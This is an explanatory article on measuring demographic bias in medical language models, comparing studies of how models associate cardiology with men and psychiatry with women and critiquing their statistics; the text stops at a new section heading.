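# Why demographic bias in medical language models differs between specialties

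## How demographic bias in a medical specialty is measured

Demographic bias in a medical language model is a systematic difference in the model's output that varies with a patient's social group, such as sex, race or income, and that the clinical facts do not justify. Its direction can reverse between specialties. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on short patient cases that omitted the patient's sex and were written so that sex should not affect the first steps of diagnosis. The models had to answer "male" or "female", and all four labelled every cardiology case male and every psychiatry case female.

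A one-word guess does not harm anyone by itself. Researchers need other measurements to find out whether the same models would miss more heart attacks in women or recommend fewer tests for them, and a model can do well on one of these measurements but badly on another.

### Language models and specialties

A language model produces text piece by piece. At each step it computes how probable every possible next piece is, given the text so far, and picks one. Developers shape those probabilities by training the model on very large amounts of human writing. The choice can be partly random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

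Doctors have taken up these systems quickly. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of the physicians who answered the question used AI for at least one task in their practice. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to help with diagnosis. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, from October 2026, describes how 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence, an AI tool for looking up clinical information. About 52% of their queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and they often asked about areas outside their own specialty. Clinicians asking about an area they don't know well are less likely to notice that an answer has changed with the patient's race or sex.

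Patients use the same kind of system directly. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, found that 29% of US adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Users' reasons range from seeking a diagnosis to understanding lab results, according to a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center.

Studies define specialties differently. *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz, 2024) uses the label that the medical journal JAMA attaches to each of its published Clinical Challenge cases. Tsintsiper and colleagues wrote 50 cases across 44 specialties and subspecialties, divided much like the clinics of a large hospital. Other studies focus on single conditions or complaints. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 18 conditions, and *ChatGPT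 provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain* (2024) covers one complaint.

These units can place the same patient in different specialties. A woman with chest pain and palpitations is an emergency case by complaint and a cardiology case if she turns out to have an abnormal heart rhythm, but a model's diagnosis of panic disorder would place her in psychiatry. Some test sets are not divided by specialty. For *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) drew 150 questions from a US medical licensing collection without sorting them by field, and they warn that their results cannot support conclusions about any one specialty.

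### Three measures

Representation skew is a gap between the demographic mix of patients a model assumes or generates for a condition and a stated reference, such as the real patient mix. A decision shift is a change in the recommended test, treatment, urgency or referral when only the patient's demographic description changes. An accuracy gap is a difference between demographic groups in how often the model is right.

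In an invented example, men make up 60% of heart attack patients in the reference figures. A researcher asks a model to write 100 heart attack cases, and 85 of them describe men. The representation skew is 85% minus 60%, or 25 percentage points towards men.

The researcher then writes a vignette, a short patient case for testing a clinician or a model. It describes a 58-year-old with chest tightness, sweating and nausea, and the correct diagnosis is a heart attack. The researcher gives the case to the model 100 times with a male patient and 100 times with a female patient, each time asking for the most likely diagnosis and the next test. The model diagnoses a heart attack in 90 of the male runs and 78 of the female runs, an accuracy gap of 12 percentage points. It recommends an immediate electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, in 97 runs of each set. The decision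 shift is zero because chest tightness at 58 calls for an ECG whether the suspected cause is a heart attack or a panic attack. A researcher who asked only about the ECG would have found no bias, but might well have found some by asking about an emergency procedure to open a blocked artery, because that decision depends on the diagnosis.

Results from real studies also depend on the measure used. In the chest pain study, the older ChatGPT 3.5 recommended an ECG first for 64% of men and 65% of women, but in the study's risk-score models, being male raised the score by 3.2% on average. Purkayastha and colleagues found that the most accurate of their six models, Google's MedGemma 27B, answered 87.1% of questions correctly but changed 16.0% of its answers when they added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex.

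Representation skew also depends on the reference population. Docking and colleagues compared the models' invented patients with published US figures for each disease. If 60% of a model's HIV cases were Black patients and the US figure was 40%, they recorded +20, and they treated differences of more than 20 points as significant. Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, compared simulated UK patients with the 2021 census for England and Wales. A census is a better reference for a general group of patients than for patients with one disease. The invented model's 85 men would show a skew of 35 points instead of 25 if the reference population were half male, even though the model had not changed. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of Chinese models, used China's national prevalence data and included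 education, income and health insurance among the attributes, so its results are relative to a different population and cover more groups.

### The counterfactual test

Researchers usually find decision shifts with the counterfactual test, in which they rerun the same vignette with only the patient's demographic description changed.

1. The researcher chooses a vignette in which the attribute should not alter the right answer.
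2. The researcher writes versions that differ only in the words for sex, race or another attribute.
3. The model receives each version with identical instructions, preferably many times.
4. The researcher compares the answers in pairs. The share of cases in which the decision changes is the flip rate.
5. The researcher reruns the identical vignette to see how often the decision changes anyway, a rate known as the instability floor.

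Researchers have to choose the cases carefully. For *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026), Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues started with 330 published radiology cases and removed 44 because the disease was much more common in one sex. Benkirane and colleagues removed cases about pregnancy and women's health, and any that already stated the patient's ethnicity.

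Researchers also disagree about how much of a case to change. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *MEDEQUALQA*, changed only the pronouns (he, she or they) and kept the critical symptoms constant. Horiuchi and colleagues varied race and sex at the same place in the opening sentence of every case, producing eight versions of each. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, stated race and sex explicitly in one arm of their test and signalled them only through the patient's name in another. They suspected that an explicit label might prompt a more guarded answer than a name would. They used two names per group to avoid mistaking the effect of a single name for a group effect.

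The same swap can be done on real records, where it can also measure an accuracy gap. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) made a male and a female version of each of 50 hospital notes from patients with cardiovascular disease. They ran every version through GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 100 times and compared its ranked lists of ten diagnoses with the patient's discharge diagnosis.

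Editing a case to add demographic details can introduce errors that also change a model's answers. Purkayastha and colleagues report that 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) changed after they added a demographic sentence. But their program inserted an age of 45 whenever it found no age in the opening of the original question, even when the case concerned a newborn. Some of those answers may have changed because the case no longer made sense. The researchers therefore present the exercise as a stress test and do not claim to have isolated the effect of race or sex.

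### Percentage points and odds ratios

Studies report the size of a difference in percentage points or as an odds ratio, which are easy to confuse. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in a comparison group. The odds are the probability p that the outcome happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p / (1 − p). An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups.

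Suppose a model recommends a heart scan for 10% of women and 15% of men. The difference is 5 percentage points. The odds are 10/90, or 0.111, for women and 15/85, or 0.176, for men, so the odds ratio for men against women is 0.176 / 0.111, about 1.59. Someone writing a press release could also describe the same result as a 50% higher rate for men.

The percentage-point difference that corresponds to a given odds ratio depends on the baseline rate. If the model recommended the scan for 50% of women, an odds ratio of 1.59 would put men at about 61%, a difference of 11 points. A 5-point rise from 50% would give an odds ratio of only 1.22. A reader therefore needs to know the baseline in at least one of the two specialties to tell whether an odds ratio of 1.6 in cardiology is a larger bias than a 5-point difference in psychiatry.

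Horiuchi and colleagues report both percentages and ratios, which makes their results easier to judge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed 54.0% of cases correctly when the patient was an Asian man and 57.3% when he was a Black man. The difference is 3.3 percentage points, or an odds ratio of 0.87, where a value below 1 means lower odds for the group named first. Studies of human doctors often report only the ratio. *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders*, a 2026 review of such studies, includes one in which women's adjusted odds of coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, were 0.66 times men's. Depending on how common the procedure was among men, that could mean about 7% of women and 10% of men had it, or 73% of women and 80% of men.

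### When a difference is justified

A measured difference in a model's answers is not necessarily wrong. For example, a model should list ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb, as a possible cause of sudden lower abdominal pain in a 30-year-old woman but not in a man. A counterfactual test that changes only the patient's sex would record this difference even though it is medically appropriate.

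A model is in error if it rates a Black patient's pain lower than a White patient's when both have the same broken thigh bone, because nothing about the fracture supports the difference. People have made the same error. Young and Matthews cite an experiment in which half of the White medical trainees believed in biological differences between Black and White people that do not exist, and those trainees gave lower ratings to a Black patient's pain. *Same child, different risk*, a 2026 study of childhood obesity, describes an earlier test in which four commercial language models repeated similar claims from debunked race-based medicine.

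Many cases are less clear, and someone with clinical knowledge has to decide them. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders compared pairs of answers to questions that differed in the patient's identity, and judged that the answers should not differ in 91% of the pairs. A test that counted every difference as bias would have misjudged some of the remaining 9%. Differences in disease frequency are the hardest to judge. If a condition is more common in women, that is a reason to consider it sooner in a woman, but a poor reason to assume that every patient is a woman.

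### Where the method came from

Much of this approach goes back to a 2024 study of OpenAI's GPT-4 by Zack and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They tested how the model wrote cases for medical education, reasoned about diagnoses, drew up clinical plans, and subjectively assessed patients. Docking and colleagues later reused the study's case-writing method, with ten differently worded prompts and 100 runs of each per condition. Krieger and colleagues adapted its case-writing prompts and its request for ten ranked diagnoses.

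GPT-4's results varied with the measure used, as in the invented heart case. Docking and colleagues report that the model misrepresented the racial mix by more than 20 points in 12 of 18 conditions, and the gender mix in 12 of 18 as well. Benkirane and colleagues cite findings that GPT-4 was 9% less likely to recommend advanced imaging when the patient was Black, and 8% less likely to rate heart stress testing as highly important when the patient was a woman. These figures could mean percentage points or percentages of the baseline rate, which are very different amounts when the baseline is low. Krieger and colleagues note, however, that the GPT-4 study found no consistent pattern in diagnostic accuracy between the sexes.

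*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review of 24 such studies, drawn from five databases and available by mid-2024. Sixteen examined gender and eleven examined race or ethnicity. Age, disability, income and sexual orientation received far less attention, and almost nobody had studied non-binary patients. In the newer models, bias appeared mainly in generated text, such as vignettes and discharge instructions, and less in predictions, such as which diagnostic test to order.

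The review's headline figure, that 22 of the 24 studies found bias, needs some caution because its own table lists four studies that found little or no bias. Several of the other studies concern recommendation letters, legal language or advice to students rather than any medical specialty. Omar and colleagues add that journals publish negative results less often, and they found that seven of the studies either did not address confounding factors or left it unclear whether they had.

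## Studies that compare specialties side by side

Most studies of demographic bias test one specialty, or pool cases from many and report a single figure. Comparing a cardiology result from one paper with a psychiatry result from another is risky because the papers usually also differ in their models, prompts and measures. Only a few studies have tested several specialties the same way. Three of them look at gender, and each measures something different: the sex a model assigns to an undescribed patient, the wording of a model's explanations, and the importance a model assigns to a patient's gender when it is given the role of a male or female doctor. None of the three breaks down its results by both race and specialty.

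### Guessing the patient's sex

The February 2026 study by Tsintsiper and colleagues covers the most fields, using 50 vignettes written by clinicians. The researchers tested four general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini (which they call ChatGPT), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. All four were widely used at the time, but their developers have since released much stronger models.

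In the first experiment, the models had to choose between male and female. The researchers ran every vignette ten times at each of three temperatures, which gave 500 answers per model per temperature. They used an even split as the reference because nothing in the vignettes indicated either sex.

None of the models labelled equal numbers of cases female and male. At the middle temperature, 0.5, ChatGPT labelled 70% of cases female, DeepSeek 61%, Claude 59% and Gemini 37%. Temperature made almost no difference to these shares. ChatGPT's, for example, was 70% at the lowest setting and 72% at the highest.

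The results by specialty were far more lopsided. All four models labelled every case in psychiatry, rheumatology (joint and autoimmune disease) and haematology (blood disease) female, and every case in cardiology and urology male. In pulmonology (lung disease) and endocrinology (hormone disorders), the label depended on the model.

ChatGPT chose "female" for most patients but never for a cardiology patient, and Gemini chose "male" for most patients but never for a psychiatry patient. Something in those vignettes outweighed each model's overall tendency. Tsintsiper and colleagues think it was stereotyped language learned in training, and they doubt that real differences in disease frequency could lead a model to give the same answer for 100% of the patients in a specialty.

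In their discussion, the researchers describe cardiology as a field that the models labelled female, which is the opposite of their results. Readers who look up the cardiology result may therefore find it reported both ways.

### How many vignettes stand behind each field

The 50 vignettes covered 44 specialties. If every specialty had at least one, only six were left over, so at least 38 specialties had exactly one. Where the results show 20 out of 20, the researchers ran two vignettes ten times each.

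A model that answers consistently will give the same label on all ten runs of a vignette, so in a field with a single vignette it can score only 0% or 100% female. A score of 100% shows that the model was consistent about that patient, but it is little evidence of how the model would label other patients in the same field. For example, the model might well label a cardiology vignette about crushing chest pain differently from one about palpitations.

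Two vignettes are weak evidence. If a model labels two out of two cardiology vignettes male, the share of all such vignettes that it would label male could still be as low as 22% (one-sided 95% confidence limit). With ten out of ten, that lower limit would be 74%. Running the same two vignettes more times does not raise it.

Agreement between four models is better evidence than one model's answer, but some agreement would occur by chance. If each model picked a fixed label for each vignette at random, at its own overall rate, all four would pick "female" for about 9% of vignettes (0.70 × 0.61 × 0.59 × 0.37) and "male" for about 3%. About five of the 44 single-vignette fields would then be unanimous. Real models respond to the wording of a vignette rather than picking at random, and all four may have responded to the same words. Still, a handful of unanimous fields would not be surprising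 even if specialty had no effect.

The overall skews are also less certain than the reported confidence intervals suggest. The study gives ChatGPT's share of female labels as 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 74%. That interval is calculated as if all 500 answers were independent, but they come from only 50 vignettes. Counting each vignette once would widen it to roughly 57% to 83%. The intervals for Claude (about 45% to 73%) and DeepSeek (about 47% to 75%) would then both include an even split.

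The specialty pattern could still be right. Tsintsiper and colleagues have published their vignettes and code, so anyone could write ten more cardiology cases and test the models on them. Until someone does, the safest reading is that the models made the same guesses about a very small number of patients.

### Letting the models decline to answer

In the second experiment, the researchers used the same vignettes but let the models abstain. ChatGPT, which had shown the strongest skew, abstained every time. Claude abstained 84% of the time, Gemini about 80% and DeepSeek 58%.

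The remaining answers were mostly balanced. DeepSeek labelled 22% of cases female and 20% male, and Gemini labelled 10% each way, so it no longer leaned towards men. Only Claude still had a clear skew, with 12% female and 4% male, but those labels made up about 80 of its 500 answers, the equivalent of eight vignettes.

Tsintsiper and colleagues write that abstaining made ChatGPT uninformative, and suggest that it may reflect excessive caution. That seems harsh, because the vignettes were written to give no information about sex, so declining to guess was the right answer. A more serious concern is that sex can still influence the medical reasoning of a model that declines to state it, once a user supplies the patient's sex. The third experiment tested this.

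### Comparing lists of diagnoses

The third experiment was a counterfactual test on the patient's sex. The researchers asked for the five most likely diagnoses in order. They then sorted each pair of lists by whether the two were identical, had the same five diagnoses in a different order, or differed in at least one diagnosis.

At temperature 0.5, the share of pairs with at least one different diagnosis ranged from 58% for DeepSeek and Gemini to 78% for ChatGPT. The results of all three experiments at that temperature are below.

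| Model | Labelled female when forced to choose | Abstained when allowed | Male and female lists contained different diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) | 70% | 100% | 78% |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 58% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 84% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 80% | 58% |

A single different item out of five is enough to put a pair in the last column, so those percentages can reflect small differences. The researchers also calculated the Jaccard similarity of each pair, which is the number of diagnoses the two lists share divided by the number of distinct diagnoses across both. Two lists of five that share four diagnoses have six distinct ones between them, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. The models' average similarity ranged from 0.66 to 0.78, so a typical pair shared about four of its five diagnoses. The order varied more, with the same diagnosis appearing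 at the same rank in both lists between 53% and 67% of the time.

Some of the difference comes from randomness rather than sex. Raising the temperature, which changes only the amount of randomness, increased ChatGPT's share of pairs with different diagnoses from 62% at the lowest setting to 90% at the highest. Estimating the random part requires measuring the instability floor, which is how much two lists for the same patient differ.

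The experiment also does not show which patients would get less accurate diagnoses, because the researchers measured how similar the two lists were without scoring either against a correct diagnosis. The similarity figures are averages over all 50 vignettes. The 100% results for cardiology and psychiatry come only from the guessing experiment and do not show that a woman's list of possible heart conditions was worse than a man's.

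### Scoring the wording of explanations

Benkirane and colleagues also compared specialties, but with a very different method. They collected 1,734 cases, published between 2013 and 2024, from the JAMA Clinical Challenge, a series in which doctors read a difficult case of about 250 words and choose one of four answers. Of the original patients, 50.6% were men and 47.9% were women. The researchers rewrote each case they used into versions with a male, a female and a gender-neutral patient, combined with several ethnicities.

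Each model had to pick an answer and explain it. To compare specialties, the researchers used embeddings to score how masculine or feminine the language of the explanations was. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program called an encoder assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The numbers can be treated as coordinates, with each text as a point in a space of many dimensions. The method has five steps.

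1. Take 100 everyday sentences and write a gender-swapped copy of each, for example changing "he" to "she".
2. Compute the embedding of both versions and subtract one from the other. The result is an arrow that points from one gender to the other.
3. Find the single direction that best fits all 100 arrows, using a standard technique called principal component analysis. This is the gender direction, g. It accounted for 73% of the variation among the arrows.
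4. Compute the embedding e of the text to be scored and measure how far it lies along the gender direction. The formula is (e · g) / |g|, where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |g| is the length of g. Positive values are feminine and negative values are masculine.
5. For a more detailed score, repeat the comparison word by word. Each word's closeness to the gender direction is multiplied by its importance in the text, and the results are added up.

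The word-by-word result is called the Bias Score. The researchers compute one total for masculine-leaning words and another for feminine-leaning words, then average the two. For GPT-3.5's explanations of cases with male patients, the totals were −2.11 and 0.69, which average −0.71. The researchers call this average the "median Bias Score".

The scores by specialty come from GPT-4o mini, before the researchers retrained it in an attempt to reduce its bias.

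| Field | Median Bias Score | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmology | 1.38 | feminine |
| Psychiatry | 0.97 | feminine |
| Diagnostic test interpretation | 0.88 | feminine |
| Dermatology | 0.50 | feminine |
| General medicine | 0.49 | feminine |
| Neurosurgery | −0.76 | masculine |
| Cardiology | −1.24 | masculine |

Cardiology had the most masculine score and ophthalmology (eye disease) the most feminine, 2.62 points apart. The patient's gender made a larger difference than the specialty. Depending on the patient's ethnicity, explanations about female patients scored between 2.35 and 3.70, and explanations about male patients between −1.97 and −1.33. The gap between them is unsurprising, because an explanation of a woman's case usually contains words such as "she" and "her".

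### What a masculine explanation means for a patient

A masculine score in cardiology describes the vocabulary of the model's explanations, so it does not mean that the model treated women with heart disease worse. An explanation can recommend the right treatment for a woman and still score as masculine.

The lean may even come from the encoder. In sample scores from Benkirane and colleagues, the sentence "someone is a nurse" scores 0.22 on the scale from step 4, although it mentions no gender. It scores as feminine because the encoder, which learned from human writing, places the word "nurse" nearer to the feminine end. If the encoder places words like "coronary" nearer to the masculine end, a neutral explanation of a heart attack would also score as masculine, whichever model wrote it. Scoring the discussions that JAMA's own contributors wrote for the same cases would help separate the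 encoder's effect from the model's. If their cardiology discussions also scored as masculine, the model's lean there would match the way cardiologists write.

The study's accuracy figures are another reason to judge a model's wording separately from its effect on care. On cases from five fields, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 70.8% correctly for male patients, 70.7% for female patients and 70.6% for gender-neutral ones. Google's Gemini had a larger gap, with 45.3% for men and 47.6% for women. In another comparison, a change of instructions did not alter GPT-3.5's accuracy for Arab patients but moved the Bias Score of its explanations by 0.51 towards the feminine. The researchers take such results as a sign that correct answers can rest on biased reasoning. A more modest reading is that the language of an explanation can change without changing the answer, and a clinician who acts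 only on the answer would not be affected. The study does not report accuracy by specialty, so readers cannot check whether the fields with the most gendered language also had the largest accuracy gaps.

The specialty scores are also reported inconsistently in places. The researchers define positive scores as feminine, but they describe the retrained model's score of 1.83 for cases about interpreting diagnostic tests as an extreme masculine bias. Their table lists the score as −1.83, which fits the definition, so the text is probably missing a minus sign. The same passage also counts these cases among the most feminine for both versions of the model, which cannot be right if the score is −1.83. The cardiology scores match in the text and table.

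This experiment also used a small test set of 96 original cases, which the researchers expanded to 1,520 by varying gender and ethnicity. An even split over seven fields would give about 14 original cases each. The paper's list of fields for the experiment leaves out ophthalmology and psychiatry, although both have scores, so it is unclear how many cases those two scores are based on. The table gives no margins of error. With so few cases, the 0.01 difference between general medicine and dermatology is not meaningful, and even the order of the top three could easily change with a different sample. Benkirane and colleagues, who published the work in the proceedings of a language technology conference in April 2025, acknowledge that more original cases would have allowed a better comparison between specialties. The study also involved no clinicians.

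### Giving the model a gender

Both of these studies examine the patient's gender. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, instead changed the gender of the doctor that the model was playing. They instructed six models to answer as a female doctor, a male doctor, or a doctor of unspecified gender, and left the patient's description unchanged. This has some practical interest because companies that build medical chatbots often give them a name and a personality.

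The cases come from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that pairs a short case with a photograph or scan. The researchers gave the models a written description in place of each image. They kept only the 117 cases for which experts judged that an earlier model had described the image correctly, which removed every case rated hard. The models chose a diagnosis for each case from a list. In one prompt they also had to say whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis, and in a separate prompt whether it was necessary.

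The diagnoses hardly changed with the doctor's gender. GPT-4.1 was either right in all three roles or wrong in all three in 97.4% of cases, and even the least consistent model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, reached 91.5%. The models were much less consistent about whether the patient's gender was relevant. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer in all three roles in only 59.0% of cases. It was more likely to call the patient's gender relevant or necessary when it played a male doctor than when it played a female doctor.

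Liu and colleagues broke down these judgements by specialty for Llama and GPT-4.1. In cardiology, Llama judged the patient's gender relevant in 23.1% of cases in the role of a female doctor and 30.8% in the role of a male doctor. It judged gender necessary in 0% and 15.4% of cases, respectively. In neurology, Llama judged gender relevant in 0% of cases as a female doctor, 33.3% as a male doctor and 50% as a doctor of unspecified gender. GPT-4.1 judged it relevant in 16.7% of cases in all three roles.

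These percentages represent very few patients. The researchers give the share of the 117 cases for only two fields, dermatology (22.2%, or 26 cases) and gastroenterology (12.8%, or 15 cases). The other counts can be estimated because each percentage must correspond to a whole number of cases. The cardiology figures fit 13 cases, so 23.1% against 30.8% would be three cases against four, and 0% against 15.4% would be none against two. The neurology figures fit as few as six cases, the pulmonology figures nine, and the infectious disease figures as few as five.

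Some of the answers are also logically inconsistent. A fact that is necessary for a diagnosis must also be relevant to it, so gender should never be rated necessary more often than relevant. Yet in infectious disease, with the doctor's gender unspecified, GPT-4.1 rated the patient's gender relevant in 20% of cases and necessary in 40%. Llama's answers had the same inconsistency in gastroenterology and pulmonology when it was given the role of a male doctor. The two questions were in separate prompts, so a model could not use its earlier answer. Even so, these results suggest that the models did not assess the importance of gender consistently, and that small differences between specialties should not be taken seriously.

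Liu and colleagues similarly see the inconsistency as a general weakness of the models rather than a problem of particular fields, because it appears in many specialties. They did not assess whether the patient's gender was relevant to each diagnosis, so their results cannot show which of Llama's answers was better. The paper describes a male-doctor model that puts a woman's chest pain down to stress, but this is a hypothetical example of what could go wrong.

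### Ranking applicants for specialist training

In another comparison across specialties, from 2024, researchers asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral Large to rank invented applicants for residency programmes, the hospital posts in which US doctors train in a specialty. The applicants had the same qualifications but differed in race and gender, which the researchers stated directly in one version and indicated only through names in another. They compared the models' choices with the actual make-up of each specialty's workforce.

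The design resembles a counterfactual test on patients, so the results are easy to misuse. If a model preferred women for psychiatry programmes, it would have a bias about who should become a psychiatrist, but this would not show that it expects psychiatric patients to be women or treats female patients differently. The reference population also differs, because the demographics of a specialty's doctors can be quite unlike those of its patients.

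### Where the studies agree

The table below puts the patient studies together. The case numbers count original cases, without repeated runs or rewritten versions.

| Field | Measure | Direction | Cases | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology, urology | Forced guess of the patient's sex | Male in all four models | About one per field | Tsintsiper and colleagues |
| Psychiatry, rheumatology, haematology | Forced guess of the patient's sex | Female in all four models | About one per field | Tsintsiper and colleagues |
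| Pulmonology, endocrinology | Forced guess of the patient's sex | Depends on the model | About one per field | Tsintsiper and colleagues |
| Cardiology, neurosurgery | Wording of explanations | Masculine | Not stated; 96 in the whole test set | Benkirane and colleagues |
| Ophthalmology, psychiatry, diagnostic tests, dermatology, general medicine | Wording of explanations | Feminine | Not stated; 96 in the whole test set | Benkirane and colleagues |
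| Cardiology | Llama's view that the patient's gender is necessary | Higher when playing a man | About 13 | Liu and colleagues |
| Neurology | Llama's view that the patient's gender is relevant | Higher when playing a man | As few as 6 | Liu and colleagues |

The two methods agree most clearly on cardiology and psychiatry. When forced to guess whether a patient was a man or a woman, the models chose men for cardiology and women for psychiatry, and the language of GPT-4o mini's explanations leaned the same way. The methods have almost nothing in common, so their agreement is more persuasive than either result alone.

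The agreement between the two studies is still weak evidence, because two directions would both match by chance a quarter of the time. The studies are also not fully independent, because GPT-4o mini wrote the explanations in one and is the model called "ChatGPT" in the other. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made the same guesses about cardiology and psychiatry, so the pattern is not limited to one company's model, but nobody has scored the wording of those three models' explanations by specialty.

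Both results also concern what a model associates with a field. Neither study measured a decision shift or an accuracy gap by specialty. Liu and colleagues didn't either. They changed the doctor's gender rather than the patient's, and reported each model's overall diagnostic accuracy. Evidence that a model recommends different care for men and women in cardiology has to come from studies of cardiology alone.

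## Cardiology and the view that models repeat a field's written record

A language model never examines a patient. What it associates with heart disease comes from text, such as textbooks, trial reports, teaching cases, hospital notes and websites, and from later training in which people grade its answers. If the writing of one specialty mostly describes men and the writing of another mostly describes women, a model could pick up both habits. The argument has three premises:

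1. Each specialty's writing describes some groups of patients more than others, and the favoured groups differ between specialties.
2. A model trained on that writing learns the same links between diseases and groups.
3. Those links affect the cases the model invents, the diagnoses it lists and the care it recommends.

If all three are true, models should show the same bias as a specialty's written record. Cardiology looks like a good example, because its research has long centred on men and all four models in the sex-guessing test labelled every cardiology case male.

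### Women's share of heart trials

Trials are the easiest part of the written record to count, because registries list the sex of participants. Rivera, Magalong and colleagues (2025), in *Participation of Women in Cardiovascular Trials From 2017 to 2023*, examined 1,079 trials with 1.4 million participants, of whom 41.0% were women. For each trial, they divided women's share of participants by women's share of people with the disease. A result of 1 means the two shares were equal, and the researchers treated anything below 0.8 as too few women.

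Cardiology trials include too many men, but not for every condition. The median trial enrolled far fewer women than expected for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm (0.59), for coronary heart disease (0.66) and for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks (0.71). Trials of pulmonary hypertension, or high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, enrolled more women than expected (1.30). In trials of ordinary high blood pressure, women made up 50.3% of participants. *Consideration of sex/gender aspects in cardiovascular clinical trials*, a review of 1,593 trials, similarly reports that women made up 38.5% of participants overall but only 24.0% in the median trial of ischaemic heart disease, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood.

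The comparison with other specialties supports the argument less. *Enrollment of female participants in United States drug and device phase 1-3* (Sosinsky, Rich-Edwards and colleagues, 2022) compared three fields across 1,433 US trials from 2016 to 2019. The last column below is the first percentage divided by the second.

| Field | Women among trial participants | Women among patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
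| Cardiovascular disease | 41.9% | 49% | 0.86 |
| Cancer | 41.0% | 51% | 0.80 |
| Psychiatry | 42.0% | 60% | 0.70 |

Women made up the same share of trial participants in psychiatry as in cardiology, and psychiatry's trials were further from the real patient mix. A model that learned who has a disease from who joins the trials would lean towards men in both fields, but the models in the sex-guessing test leaned towards women in psychiatry.

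Whether psychiatric trials enrol too few women depends on what enrolment is compared with. *Analysis of Female Enrollment and Participant Sex by Burden of Disease* (Steinberg, Turner and colleagues, 2021) compared enrolment in 20,020 US trials with years of healthy life lost to disease instead of numbers of patients. Cardiology had the lowest share of women of any field, at 41.4%. Psychiatry's trials had 2.9 percentage points more women than the burden of disease would suggest, and dermatology's were within 0.1 points of it. *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs* (Zaaijer and Groen, 2026) returned to patient numbers and covered only the decisive trials behind US drug approvals. Women were under-represented in 8 of 11 cardiovascular trials and 9 of 17 psychiatric ones, but in only 1 of 12 trials for cancers that affect both sexes.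 By any of these measures, psychiatry's trials are far from the all-female pattern in the models' guesses.

A defender of the argument could reply that trials are the wrong part of the record to examine. A teaching case that opens with "a 58-year-old man" and then describes his heart attack ties the disease to sex much more closely than a trial report, which usually mentions sex once, in a table of percentages. *Mind the Gap*, an Australian study of health research by specialty, suggests that researchers' perceptions of who gets a disease may influence recruitment more than the actual figures do. The same perceptions could guide a doctor inventing a patient for a textbook. But none of these trial reviews counted the patients in cardiology's textbooks or teaching cases, so this better version of the first premise is plausible but largely unmeasured.

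### Invented heart patients

Krieger and colleagues had both GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o write 1,000 short patient cases for each of 15 cardiovascular conditions. They then compared the share of men in these cases with US figures from national health surveys and hospital records.

GPT-4 overrepresented men for 14 of the 15 conditions, by a mean of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o, the newer model, did so for 11 conditions, by a mean of 19 points, and overrepresented women for the other four, by a mean of 17. GPT-4o was therefore less skewed towards men overall, but for some diseases it was no closer to the real figures.

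These results can be set beside the trial figures from Rivera and colleagues. For heart attacks, the trial column uses acute coronary syndrome.

| Condition | Men among US patients | Men among trial participants | Men among the model's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | about 50% | 63% | 90% (GPT-4) |
| High blood pressure | about 49% | 50% | 88% (GPT-4) |
| Heart attack | about 61% | 78% | 93% (GPT-4o) |

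Trials for heart failure and heart attack enrolled more men than women, and GPT-4's patients skew even further towards men. High blood pressure does not fit this pattern. Its trials enrolled equal numbers of men and women, and it affects both equally, yet 88% of GPT-4's patients with the condition were men. Perhaps older trials or teaching cases were more male than the recent trials in the table. Or perhaps GPT-4 associated heart patients in general with men and applied that association to every condition in cardiology, regardless of what had been written about each one.

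The temperature setting explains a little of the exaggeration. Below a temperature of 1, a model picks likely words more often than its probabilities imply. In a choice between two words, a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T. Krieger and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7. If GPT-4 had learned the 63% share of men in heart failure trials and chose the patient's sex in a single step, it would write men about 68% of the time. To write men 90% of the time, it would need to have learned a share of about 82%. Either the text GPT-4 learned from had a much higher share of men than the trials, or something else in its training widened the gap.

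### The same notes with the sex swapped

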